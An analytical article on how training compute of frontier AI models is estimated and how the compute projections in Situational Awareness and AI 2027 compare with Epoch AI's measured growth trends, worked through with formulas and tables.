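# Frontier AI training compute through 2026 compared with the projections in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

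## What training compute is and how outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the total arithmetic a developer uses to produce an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so forecasters rely on it heavily. Two widely read forecasts of advanced AI, *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and *AI 2027* (April 2025), depend on assumptions about how fast training compute would grow. Those assumptions are hard to check because the leading developers publish almost nothing about the compute behind their recent models. Most available figures are estimates by outsiders, and some are much more reliable than others.

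### Units and terms

Training compute totals are so large that people write them in scientific notation. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, which means 2.1 × 10^25, or 21 followed by 24 zeros. A difference of 20% rarely matters at this scale, and forecasters usually describe growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten.

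Analysts measure the capacity of AI chips against Nvidia's H100, the standard processor for AI training in 2023 and 2024, which can perform about 1e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A mix of chips with the computing power of 1,000 H100s is counted as 1,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). H100e measure capacity, while FLOP measure the work done over time, so one H100 running at full speed for a day would perform about 8.6e19 FLOP.

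Training runs don't reach their chips' peak speed, because chips spend some of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the main public database of training compute. Its methods guide, *Estimation*, gives a typical utilisation of 30 to 50% for large runs.

Training has two phases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. The second, post-training, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers can be scored and training reinforces whatever scored well. Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as the total used in both phases. This excludes the compute used for the developer's side experiments and for serving paying users.

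### Counting operations from parameters and tokens

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it read, the estimate is a short multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training tunes, and it reads text as tokens, fragments roughly the length of a short word. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two FLOP. Engineers call that the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, another four FLOP. Hence the standard rule:

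training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the best-documented model of its size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports.

The rule needs one adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters active for a given token are used in the computation, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the active count for such models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. If it was trained on the 36 trillion tokens that *UberWeb* lists for smaller models in the same family, the active count gives 4.8e24 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's entry for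 the model. The full count gives 5.1e25, almost eleven times as much, and would wrongly place Qwen3 above Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch prefers this method when the inputs are available, because it does not require guessing utilisation. The inputs are mostly unavailable for the models that matter most to the two forecasts, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter or token counts for their leading models.

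### Chips, speed and time

Outsiders often know more about a company's data centres than about its models. That suggests a different multiplication:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each capable of 1e15 FLOP per second, would perform 3.1e26 FLOP if it ran at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That is roughly eight times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

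Utilisation is the smallest source of uncertainty in this estimate. The same run comes to 2.3e26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9e26 at 50%. Estimates of the chip count and the duration can be much further off. A company with 100,000 H100s might train on half of them for six weeks or on all of them for five months. The second run would use about seven times as much compute, but the two would look alike in a satellite photograph.

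The method works well with good inputs. Meta disclosed that Llama 2 70B, one of its earlier models, took about 1.7 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Epoch AI assumes 40% utilisation and estimates 7.7e23 FLOP from the hardware, compared with 8.4e23 from parameters and tokens. The two estimates are within 10% of each other, but only because Meta had published the chip-hours. Such disclosure is rare. Of the 3,731 models in the same database, only 38% have any training compute figure, and only 63 have a recorded figure for the standard measure of utilisation.

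GPT-4 is the more typical case. OpenAI never published its training compute, and Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI lists 25,000 chips for it. If those were A100s, with a peak of about 3.1e14 FLOP per second each, the run would have taken about a month at full speed, or about three months at a utilisation of one third. Three months is plausible for a run of its time, so the reports are consistent with each other, though they could still be wrong.

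### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When neither the model nor the hardware is known, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Epoch reasons that, among models built with similar methods, more compute brings higher scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would normally have needed. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

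Epoch tested the procedure by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if it were secret. It estimated 3.4e24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2, against a true figure of 3.0e24, and 2.6e25 for Llama 3 405B, against 3.8e25. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24, against 1.0e24. Across all tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

The DeepSeek error suggests that the method is biased as well as noisy. A developer with better techniques gets more performance from each FLOP, so the curve overestimates its compute. Techniques improve over time, so estimates for newer models also tend to be too high. Epoch tries to limit this bias by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it didn't apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out too late for a fair comparison. Estimates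 can also be too low. In a mid-2025 list, Epoch estimated from benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25 FLOP, but a later Epoch table lists 2.1e26, more than three times as much.

Epoch also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extra compute they use to answer raises their scores without any extra training. Because the leading developers have moved to such models, the method is of little use for the training runs of 2025 and 2026.

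Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores can't show whether a forecast was right about compute separately from capabilities, because they use capability as the evidence for compute. For the same reason, they aren't independent evidence that the two went together, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

### Number formats and reinforcement learning

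Even with the chips and the dates settled, two matters of accounting can move a total severalfold.

One source of error is the number format. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16, 8 or, on newer hardware, 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and chips built for 4-bit arithmetic can roughly double the rate again. At the same utilisation, the 90-day run on 100,000 H100s would therefore come to 6.2e26 FLOP in 8-bit, compared with 3.1e26 in 16-bit. An outsider who doesn't know the format could be off by a factor of two, or four where 4-bit training is an option. Epoch gives the example of MedBERT, a medical model trained on one chip for one week. Its compute is uncertain by a factor of four because its developers did not report the number format or the chip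 settings.

Counting from parameters and tokens avoids this difficulty, since the number of operations is the same in any format. But Epoch does not adjust the total for precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer who switches to lower-precision arithmetic can double the FLOP in a run without buying more chips, and Epoch records the increase as ordinary growth.

The other accounting problem is reinforcement learning, which the rule of six times parameters times tokens misses entirely when the token count covers only the pretraining dataset. The omission made little difference for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model from January 2025. Epoch AI puts the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, at 3.4e24 FLOP and R1 at 4.0e24, about 18% more. But if a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, an estimate that leaves it out is half the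 true total, and if the developer uses three times as much, the estimate is a quarter of the total.

It is also less clear what to count, because a model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, and generating them uses compute without changing the model's parameters. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used most of its compute to simulate the games it trained on. A 2024 Epoch AI study of compute trends treated it and a related program, AlphaGo Master, as outliers. Frontier training compute after 2018 grew 3.3x a year with the two programs included and 4.2x without them. Epoch's later table lists AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5e20 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a 2016 Google translation model, which would not make it an outlier. Leaving out the simulated games would explain a revision of that size.

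Analysts also have to choose what counts as a separate run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with more post-training. By that convention, a company that releases several products from one pretrained model has done only one large run.

### Epoch's confidence labels

Epoch attaches a label to each record to indicate how far off it might be. Epoch AI defines the labels as 90% intervals:

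- Confident: within a factor of 3 in either direction, about half an OOM.
- Likely: within a factor of 10, one OOM.
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31, one and a half OOMs.

The label "Confident" applies to figures that the developer reports directly and to hardware estimates in which only the utilisation is a guess. "Likely" applies to records with more ambiguity, and "Speculative" usually applies to estimates built almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported quantities. The label covers parameters and dataset size as well as compute, and reflects whichever of the three is most uncertain.

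These intervals are so wide that an estimate for a single model can seldom show whether a forecast is running early or late. If compute grows by half an OOM a year, a Confident estimate is accurate to within about one year's growth in either direction, and a Speculative estimate to within about three years' growth.

Epoch's labels are also rough. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate, but its mid-2025 list of large models, which uses different labels, marks the same figure "Low-precision". Taken literally, the Speculative label means that GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The low end is less than Llama 2 70B used, and the high end would have taken 25,000 A100s nearly eight years. The real uncertainty is surely much smaller, probably a factor of two or three.

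### Growth rates and the historical trend

Some authors give growth as a yearly multiple and others in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The number of OOMs is the base-ten logarithm of the multiple, so growth by a factor of 5 a year is log10(5), or about 0.7 OOMs a year. OOMs can be added across years, so four years at 0.5 OOMs a year make 2 OOMs, a factor of 100.

| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
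|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25x | 0.35 | 10.3 months | 26x |
| 3.16x | 0.5 | 7.2 months | 100x |
| 3.4x | 0.53 | 6.8 months | 134x |
| 5x | 0.7 | 5.2 months | 625x |

Small differences in annual growth rate become large within a few years. Compute that grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year is, after four years, more than six times what it would have been at 0.5 OOMs a year.

The measured historical rate is the faster of those two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The 90% interval for the annual rate is 4x to 6x.

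Epoch AI estimates the growth rate of training compute from language models published since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date, and the slope gives the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports a version of this fit with 42 models, in which compute grew 4.8x a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6) and publication date accounted for 91% of the variation. The line describes the leading group as a whole, so the single largest run can be well above it.

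The choice of five models has little effect on the estimated growth rate. When Epoch AI varied the size of the leading group from one model to twenty in its 2024 study, across AI models of all kinds, the growth rates stayed fairly stable. The starting date matters more. Training compute for language models grew considerably faster before mid-2020, while they were still catching up with the largest systems in other parts of AI. For the ten largest language models, growth then settled at 5.0x a year, with a wide interval of 3.1 to 7.3. The study also extrapolated from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of May 2020, which used 3e23 FLOP. Growth of 4x a year gives 1e25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and growth of 5x gives 3e25. The estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two, but this is a weaker test than it looks because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only the data available before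 GPT-3, Epoch found rates from about 3x to 7x a year, depending on which models it counted.

The trend comes mainly from three terms of the hardware formula. In a breakdown by Epoch AI, the speed of each chip rose 1.41x a year, the number of chips in a run 1.69x, and the length of the run 1.53x. Utilisation barely changed. Run length is closest to its limit, because a run of much more than a year makes little commercial sense when better chips and methods keep arriving. Epoch therefore also calculated how much compute the same frontier hardware would have supplied in a run of fixed length, and found that it grew 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3), almost exactly half an OOM.

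The measured trend depends on the compute estimates used to fit it, and Epoch assumes that the errors in those estimates are unbiased. The fit can include only publicly known models whose compute someone has been able to estimate. If a company trains one of the world's five largest models and discloses too little for an estimate, the fit omits that model and the measured trend comes out too low.

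GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP is the common starting point for comparing the two forecasts with what followed, so an error in it affects every later multiple of GPT-4. If the true figure were 3e25, a model of 2.1e26 FLOP would be a sevenfold increase instead of a tenfold one. The difference is about 0.15 OOMs, or less than four months of growth at half an OOM a year.

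## The compute path assumed in Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The 165-page essay also covers security, China and government control of AI. For his central forecast, he assumed that the inputs to AI would keep growing at about the rate he estimated for the years before GPT-4. Physical compute has the most definite figures of these inputs.

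### Physical compute and effective compute

Aschenbrenner counted three sources of progress. Physical compute is the number of FLOP used in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency comes from better methods that reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. "Unhobbling" is his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step before answering. He estimated that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. He gave no yearly rate for unhobbling but guessed that its gains were roughly similar in size.

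The best-known number in *Situational Awareness*, a 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2027, is a projection of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by efficiency gains), not of FLOP alone. The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, projects 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth in physical compute and 1 to 3 OOMs in efficiency, with a best guess of 2 for efficiency and about 5 for the total. These best guesses imply 3 OOMs of physical compute, the top of the range, but four years of growth at half an OOM a year would give only 2, and the essay does not reconcile the two figures.

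Situational Awareness states that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equivalent model in a minute. That speedup requires all five OOMs. With physical compute alone, the same run would take about two hours at +3 OOMs and 22 hours at +2.

### Where the half OOM came from

Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for OpenAI's models: about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2 (2019), 3e23 for GPT-3 (2020) and between 8e24 and 4e25 for GPT-4 (2023). He summarised the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as 3,000x to 10,000x, but these figures give 2,000x to 10,000x. The usual estimate of 2.1e25 for GPT-4 gives about 5,000x.

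Training compute grew 3,000x to 10,000x in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 7x to 10x a year, far above half an order of magnitude (about 3.2x) a year. Situational Awareness doesn't extrapolate that rate because it treats the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a one-off. OpenAI had gone from a small experiment to filling an existing data centre, and after that each new model needed a new and much bigger cluster. But even the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was faster than 3.2x a year. At 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, it was a 70-fold increase in just under three years, or about 4.6x a year.

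*Situational Awareness* said that the compute used to train frontier systems had grown by roughly 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for a decade and a half, mainly because developers spent more and chips became more specialised for AI. It illustrated this with a chart from Epoch AI, but Epoch's own estimates were higher. One month before the essay, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) had put the growth at 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year. Training compute had grown 4.1x a year since 2010 for notable models of all kinds, and 5.3x a year for the ten largest at any time. Only a few special cases among Epoch's published fits came close to 0.5 OOMs a year.

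The most likely explanation is rounding. Aschenbrenner worked in steps of 0.5 OOMs, which he treated as 3x, and elsewhere described the largest clusters as growing 3x a year. His assumption was conservative, because compute growth would have slowed after 2022 if it had followed the rate he assumed.

Situational Awareness based its argument that growth in training compute would continue on spending already under way. Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales had risen from about $14 billion to about $90 billion in twelve months. Meta had bought 350,000 H100s, and Amazon had bought a one-gigawatt data-centre campus beside a nuclear power plant. It also cited rumours of a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Kuwait and of a $100 billion cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning for 2028. It concluded that training compute 2 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's was "very likely" by the end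 of 2027 and that an increase closer to 3 orders of magnitude was "plausible".

### The largest training clusters

A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, converts the growth rate into hardware requirements. The table below reproduces its projection for the largest single training cluster.

| Year | Scale-up | H100e | Cost | Power | Comparison for power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
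| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | ~10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | +1 OOM | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | ~100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | +2 OOMs | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | +3 OOMs | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| ~2030 | +4 OOMs | ~100 million | $1 trillion or more | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

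The first row comes from outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so this is about 10,000 H100e. The $500 million is the cost of building such a cluster, while the often quoted figure of about $100 million is the cost of renting one for the length of the run. Aschenbrenner preferred the higher figure because a developer also needs the machines for experiments, failed runs and other models.

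The later rows multiply the first by ten every two years, with one adjustment for price. At constant prices, a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. Situational Awareness reduces this to $1 trillion by assuming that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 35% a year. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes a little over five years.

Aschenbrenner assumed a constant 1 kilowatt per H100e in every row. This was already below the 1,400 watts that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated for an H100 with its cooling and networking, and he thought further efficiency gains would be limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing power per watt had been improving 1.34x a year. Seven years of improvement at that rate would cut the power for 100 million H100e from 100 GW to about 13 GW. The same study extrapolated past trends to a leading machine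 in June 2030 that costs $200 billion and draws 9 GW, a fifth of the cost and less than a tenth of the power that Aschenbrenner projected.

A shortfall in gigawatts would therefore be weak evidence against the compute forecast in Situational Awareness. If chips became unexpectedly efficient, Aschenbrenner expected developers to use the same power and get more compute from it.

The table also describes clusters, while the half-OOM trend behind it describes training runs. The two can grow at different rates because runs have also become longer, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes. Half an OOM a year closely matches the historical growth of clusters (3.2x a year with run length held fixed) but is too low for training runs, and *Situational Awareness* applied it to both.

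### Investment and chip output

Training clusters are a small part of the total, since companies also need chips to serve users and several companies are building at once. Aschenbrenner noted that only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s were in its largest training clusters. He made the following projection for the whole world, which he called a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation.

| Year | AI investment per year | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Share of US electricity | Share of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
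|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | hundreds of millions | 100% | four times |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The electricity column compares worldwide demand with US production, but Aschenbrenner didn't expect all the data centres to be in the United States.

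Investment roughly doubles each year in this table, which puts it at about $1 trillion in 2027. The largest clusters roughly triple in size each year, so they take a growing share of the world's chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would be 1 to 2% of the chips shipped in 2024, and one of 10 million would be about 10% of those shipped in 2028. Aschenbrenner expected this concentration because he thought the industry would consolidate around a few leading labs.

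The projected spending depends on AI revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Situational Awareness extrapolates that doubling to $10 billion in early 2025, then to a big technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The last date is slightly early, since revenue doubling every six months from $10 billion would not reach $100 billion until autumn 2026. Situational Awareness calls the extrapolation very naive, and a delay of a few months would hardly affect the rest of the projection.

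### A year-by-year path in FLOP

Aschenbrenner gave no FLOP figures for future models, so testing the forecast against real training runs means deriving them. The calculation is short:

largest run = 2.1e25 × 10^(0.5 × years since GPT-4)

The 2.1e25 FLOP figure for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. It is unclear when the years should begin, so the table gives results for two starting dates, the end of 2022 and the end of March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The last column shows the result of Epoch's growth of 4x to 5x a year from the same March date.

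| Date | Half an OOM a year from end of 2022 | Half an OOM a year from March 2023 | 4x to 5x a year from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 2.1e26 | 1.6e26 | 2.4e26 to 3.5e26 |
| End of 2025 | 6.6e26 | 5.0e26 | 9.5e26 to 1.8e27 |
| End of 2026 | 2.1e27 | 1.6e27 | 3.8e27 to 8.8e27 |
| End of 2027 | 6.6e27 | 5.0e27 | 1.5e28 to 4.4e28 |

If "~2026" in his cluster table means the end of 2026, the starting date that fits the table is the end of 2022. As a check, a million H100s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days would perform 3.1e27 FLOP. The second column gives 2.1e27, and a difference of less than a factor of 1.5 is acceptable for numbers this rough.

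Strictly speaking, however, Aschenbrenner counted from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. In a podcast interview transcribed in Metacast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he similarly extended the trend from the reported end of GPT-4's pretraining in 2022. Starting in August raises the figure for the end of 2026 to 3.1e27, about twice the figure from the March start. But when he discussed the four years after GPT-4, he treated it as a 2023 model and counted the four years to the end of 2027.

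The right start date depends on what is being compared. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Outsiders usually know when a model was released but not when its training ended. Measuring from August 2022 to later models' release dates therefore includes a seven-month delay, which makes the forecast look too fast even if every later model takes as long to release as GPT-4 did. The March 2023 start is suitable for comparing release dates, and the August 2022 start for clusters or training runs whose end dates are known.

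The choice of start date can decide whether a run near the line counts as ahead or behind. A model trained with 1.8e27 FLOP and released at the end of 2026 would be ahead of the path that starts in March 2023 and behind the one that starts at the end of 2022. It would be more sensible to call it on schedule. The uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute is larger than the gap between the two paths. Situational Awareness quotes a range of 8e24 to 4e25 FLOP, which would put the path from the end of 2022 anywhere from 8e26 to 4e27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

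Situational Awareness forecasts that training compute will be two to three orders of magnitude above GPT-4's by the end of 2027, a range that brackets these paths. Two orders of magnitude, the "very likely" case, is 2.1e27 FLOP, which a developer could reach a year later than the cluster table implies and still meet the forecast. Three, the "plausible" case, is 2.1e28 FLOP, which is within the range that Epoch's measured trend would have reached. The case presented as ambitious was therefore close to a continuation of the previous decade's growth rate.

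### What Aschenbrenner left uncertain

Aschenbrenner gave no probabilities for the compute path beyond "very likely" and "plausible", and he repeatedly described the figures as rough. For the trillion-dollar cluster, he thought +4.5 OOMs, about three times the compute in the table, would be well within the error bars. Epoch AI judged in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* that training runs of 2e29 FLOP, almost exactly 4 OOMs above GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. This supports the endpoint as physically possible but doesn't show that a company would choose to pay for such a run.

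Aschenbrenner expected power to be the tightest limit on supply. US electricity generation had grown barely 5% in ten years, and a new nuclear plant takes about a decade to build. He proposed using natural gas and estimated that 100 GW would need about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. He blamed climate commitments and slow permitting for most of the difficulty. A key unknown was whether developers could spread one training run over a hundred sites, which would make finding the power much easier. For chips, he thought the short-term bottlenecks were memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor, and that TSMC's capacity to make processors would become a problem only later.

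Aschenbrenner was not sure that anyone would need the largest clusters. He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, by which he meant a system that could fully automate the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Developers had also already trained on much of the useful text on the internet. If they found no way around this shortage, which he called the data wall, more compute might stop producing much better models. He considered a stall a real possibility but guessed that the labs would solve the problem.

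Situational Awareness forecast compute growth of half an order of magnitude a year for this decade only. Aschenbrenner regarded a $1 trillion cluster as close to the most that companies, or even the economy, could afford. After that, he expected spending to grow only about as fast as GDP, some 2% a year, and the one-time gains from specialising chips for AI to be largely used up.

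## The training runs assumed in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives FLOP figures for future models, which Aschenbrenner left readers to derive. The scenario follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, as it trains a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-4 between late 2024 and the end of 2027. The compute figures come from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (2025), by Dean, one of the five authors. It estimates how many AI chips the world will have, what fraction of them the leading company will use, and what fraction of those chips the company will use for training. Multiplying these by the speed of the chips and the length of the training period gives each model's compute.

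### The world's stock of AI chips

Dean expected the world's AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25x a year. Chip efficiency, meaning computing power per unit of chip area, contributes 1.35x a year, and the total area of chips produced contributes 1.65x.

Dean took the efficiency figure from Epoch AI's historical data and checked it against Nvidia's product plans. He expected Rubin, the generation that would be standard in 2027, to be six times as fast as the H100 but about 2.4 times as large. Relative to its size, that is a gain of 2.5x in three years, which is close to 1.35x a year.

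Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit AI chip production through 2027. Processor manufacturing had spare capacity, because AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023 and would need no more than about 40% by 2027. Suppliers of packaging and memory planned to expand about 1.6x a year. Dean thought they would manage 2x, but he divided that by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The result, about 1.65x a year, is close to what the suppliers had already announced. After 2027, he expected processor manufacturing to become the limit and production growth to slow to about 1.25x a year.

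| Year | AI chips produced (H100e) | Stock at year end (H100e) | Spending on AI data centres | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million | $270 billion | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million | $400 billion | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | $600 billion | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million | $1 trillion | 62 GW |

The 2025 row is based partly on announced budgets. For example, Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending, and Dean assumed that 70% of it, or $56 billion, would buy servers. At about $23,000 per H100e, that comes to 2.4 million H100e. He did the same for Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, and the five companies together account for 9.7 million of the year's 11 million H100e. Only the 2027 row includes an effect from AI helping to design chips, and that effect is small.

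The spending is close to what Aschenbrenner projected for the whole industry. The two projections differ more on power, because Dean expected the power needed per H100e to fall to 550 watts by 2027, while Aschenbrenner held it constant.

### The leading company's share

Dean used OpenAI as his example of the leading company and inferred how many chips it had from its computing costs. *The New York Times* had reported that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024. In a similar calculation on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as romeo, Dean used a rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100. At that price, $5.4 billion pays for about 246,000 H100s running all year, close to the 250,000 used in the supplement. Dean thought OpenAI had about 460,000 at the end of the year, or 5% of the world's stock.

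He projected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2027. That fourfold rise over three years is about 1.6x a year, though his summary gives 1.5x and a later section gives 1.4x. At 1.5x, the leading company's compute grows 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4x a year, or about 40-fold in three years. This is 0.53 OOMs a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate.

The projected growth is uneven, though. The company's average fleet is 250,000 H100e in 2024, 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026, so it quadruples twice before growth slows to 2.7x in 2027. The forecast for the years that have now passed was therefore 0.6 OOMs of growth a year.

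The forecast of a rising share relies more on judgement than the forecast of chip supply does. Dean estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI groups inside Google and Meta together used 21% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and would use 65% by the end of 2027. For that to happen, Google would have to devote 90% of its AI chips to frontier development, up from about 30%, and smaller buyers everywhere would have to lose share. Dean expected rising revenue and investor backing to bring this about. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown their compute faster than the industry, which matches the direction of the forecast, but there is too little data to establish a firm trend.

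### How OpenBrain uses its chips

Dean projected that OpenBrain would divide its chips between training and other work as follows. The last column covers the version of the scenario in which OpenBrain keeps racing its competitors.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fleet (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
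| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| AI doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Synthetic data is text that existing models write for later models to learn from. Dean counted the compute for it separately from training.

Post-training rises from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 60% in 2026 and 95% by late 2027. There are no large pretraining runs in 2027. OpenBrain spends that year improving the model it pretrained in 2026. As AI takes over more of the research, experiments become the largest use of OpenBrain's chips.

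Dean gave two estimates of what this would cost. In the table of compute use, the company spends $12.5 billion on compute in 2025, $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027. In the table of company finances, it spends $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion. He didn't reconcile them, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Revenue in the second table grows from $14 billion in 2025 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, overtaking compute spending in 2026.

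### From Agent-0 to Agent-4

The forecast of training runs combines all these assumptions. The last column of the table below repeats the multiplication without rounding, using 30% utilisation and counting every named month in full.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Share for training | Published figure (FLOP) | Unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 | 1.5e27 |
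| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 | 4.1e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 | 1.8e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | +1e28 | +1.1e28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | +1e28 | +1.1e28 |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 are additions because they build on the training already done for Agent-2. Their running totals are about 3e28 and 4e28.

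For Agent-1, the calculation goes as follows:

18 million H100e × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100e

648,000 × 1e15 FLOP per second × 30% ≈ 1.9e20 FLOP per second

1.9e20 × 243 days (2.1e7 seconds) ≈ 4.1e27 FLOP

The 30% utilization comes from the table of compute use. A footnote gives 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. With the even split Dean assumed in 2025, these would average 27.5% and lower the total to 3.7e27 FLOP, which still rounds to 4e27. In his forum comments, romeo used 40%, which gives a rule of thumb of 1e21 FLOP per H100 per month. By that rule, a million H100e used only for this run would match Agent-1's training compute in four months.

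### Why Agent-2 is 20 times Agent-0

The published figures for training compute in AI 2027 rise from 1e27 FLOP at the end of May 2025 to 2e28 FLOP at the end of March 2027. This 20x increase over 22 months equals 0.7 OOMs a year, or about 5x, which matches the growth rate Epoch AI measures for real frontier models. However, AI 2027 assumes the company's fleet grows only 3.4x a year.

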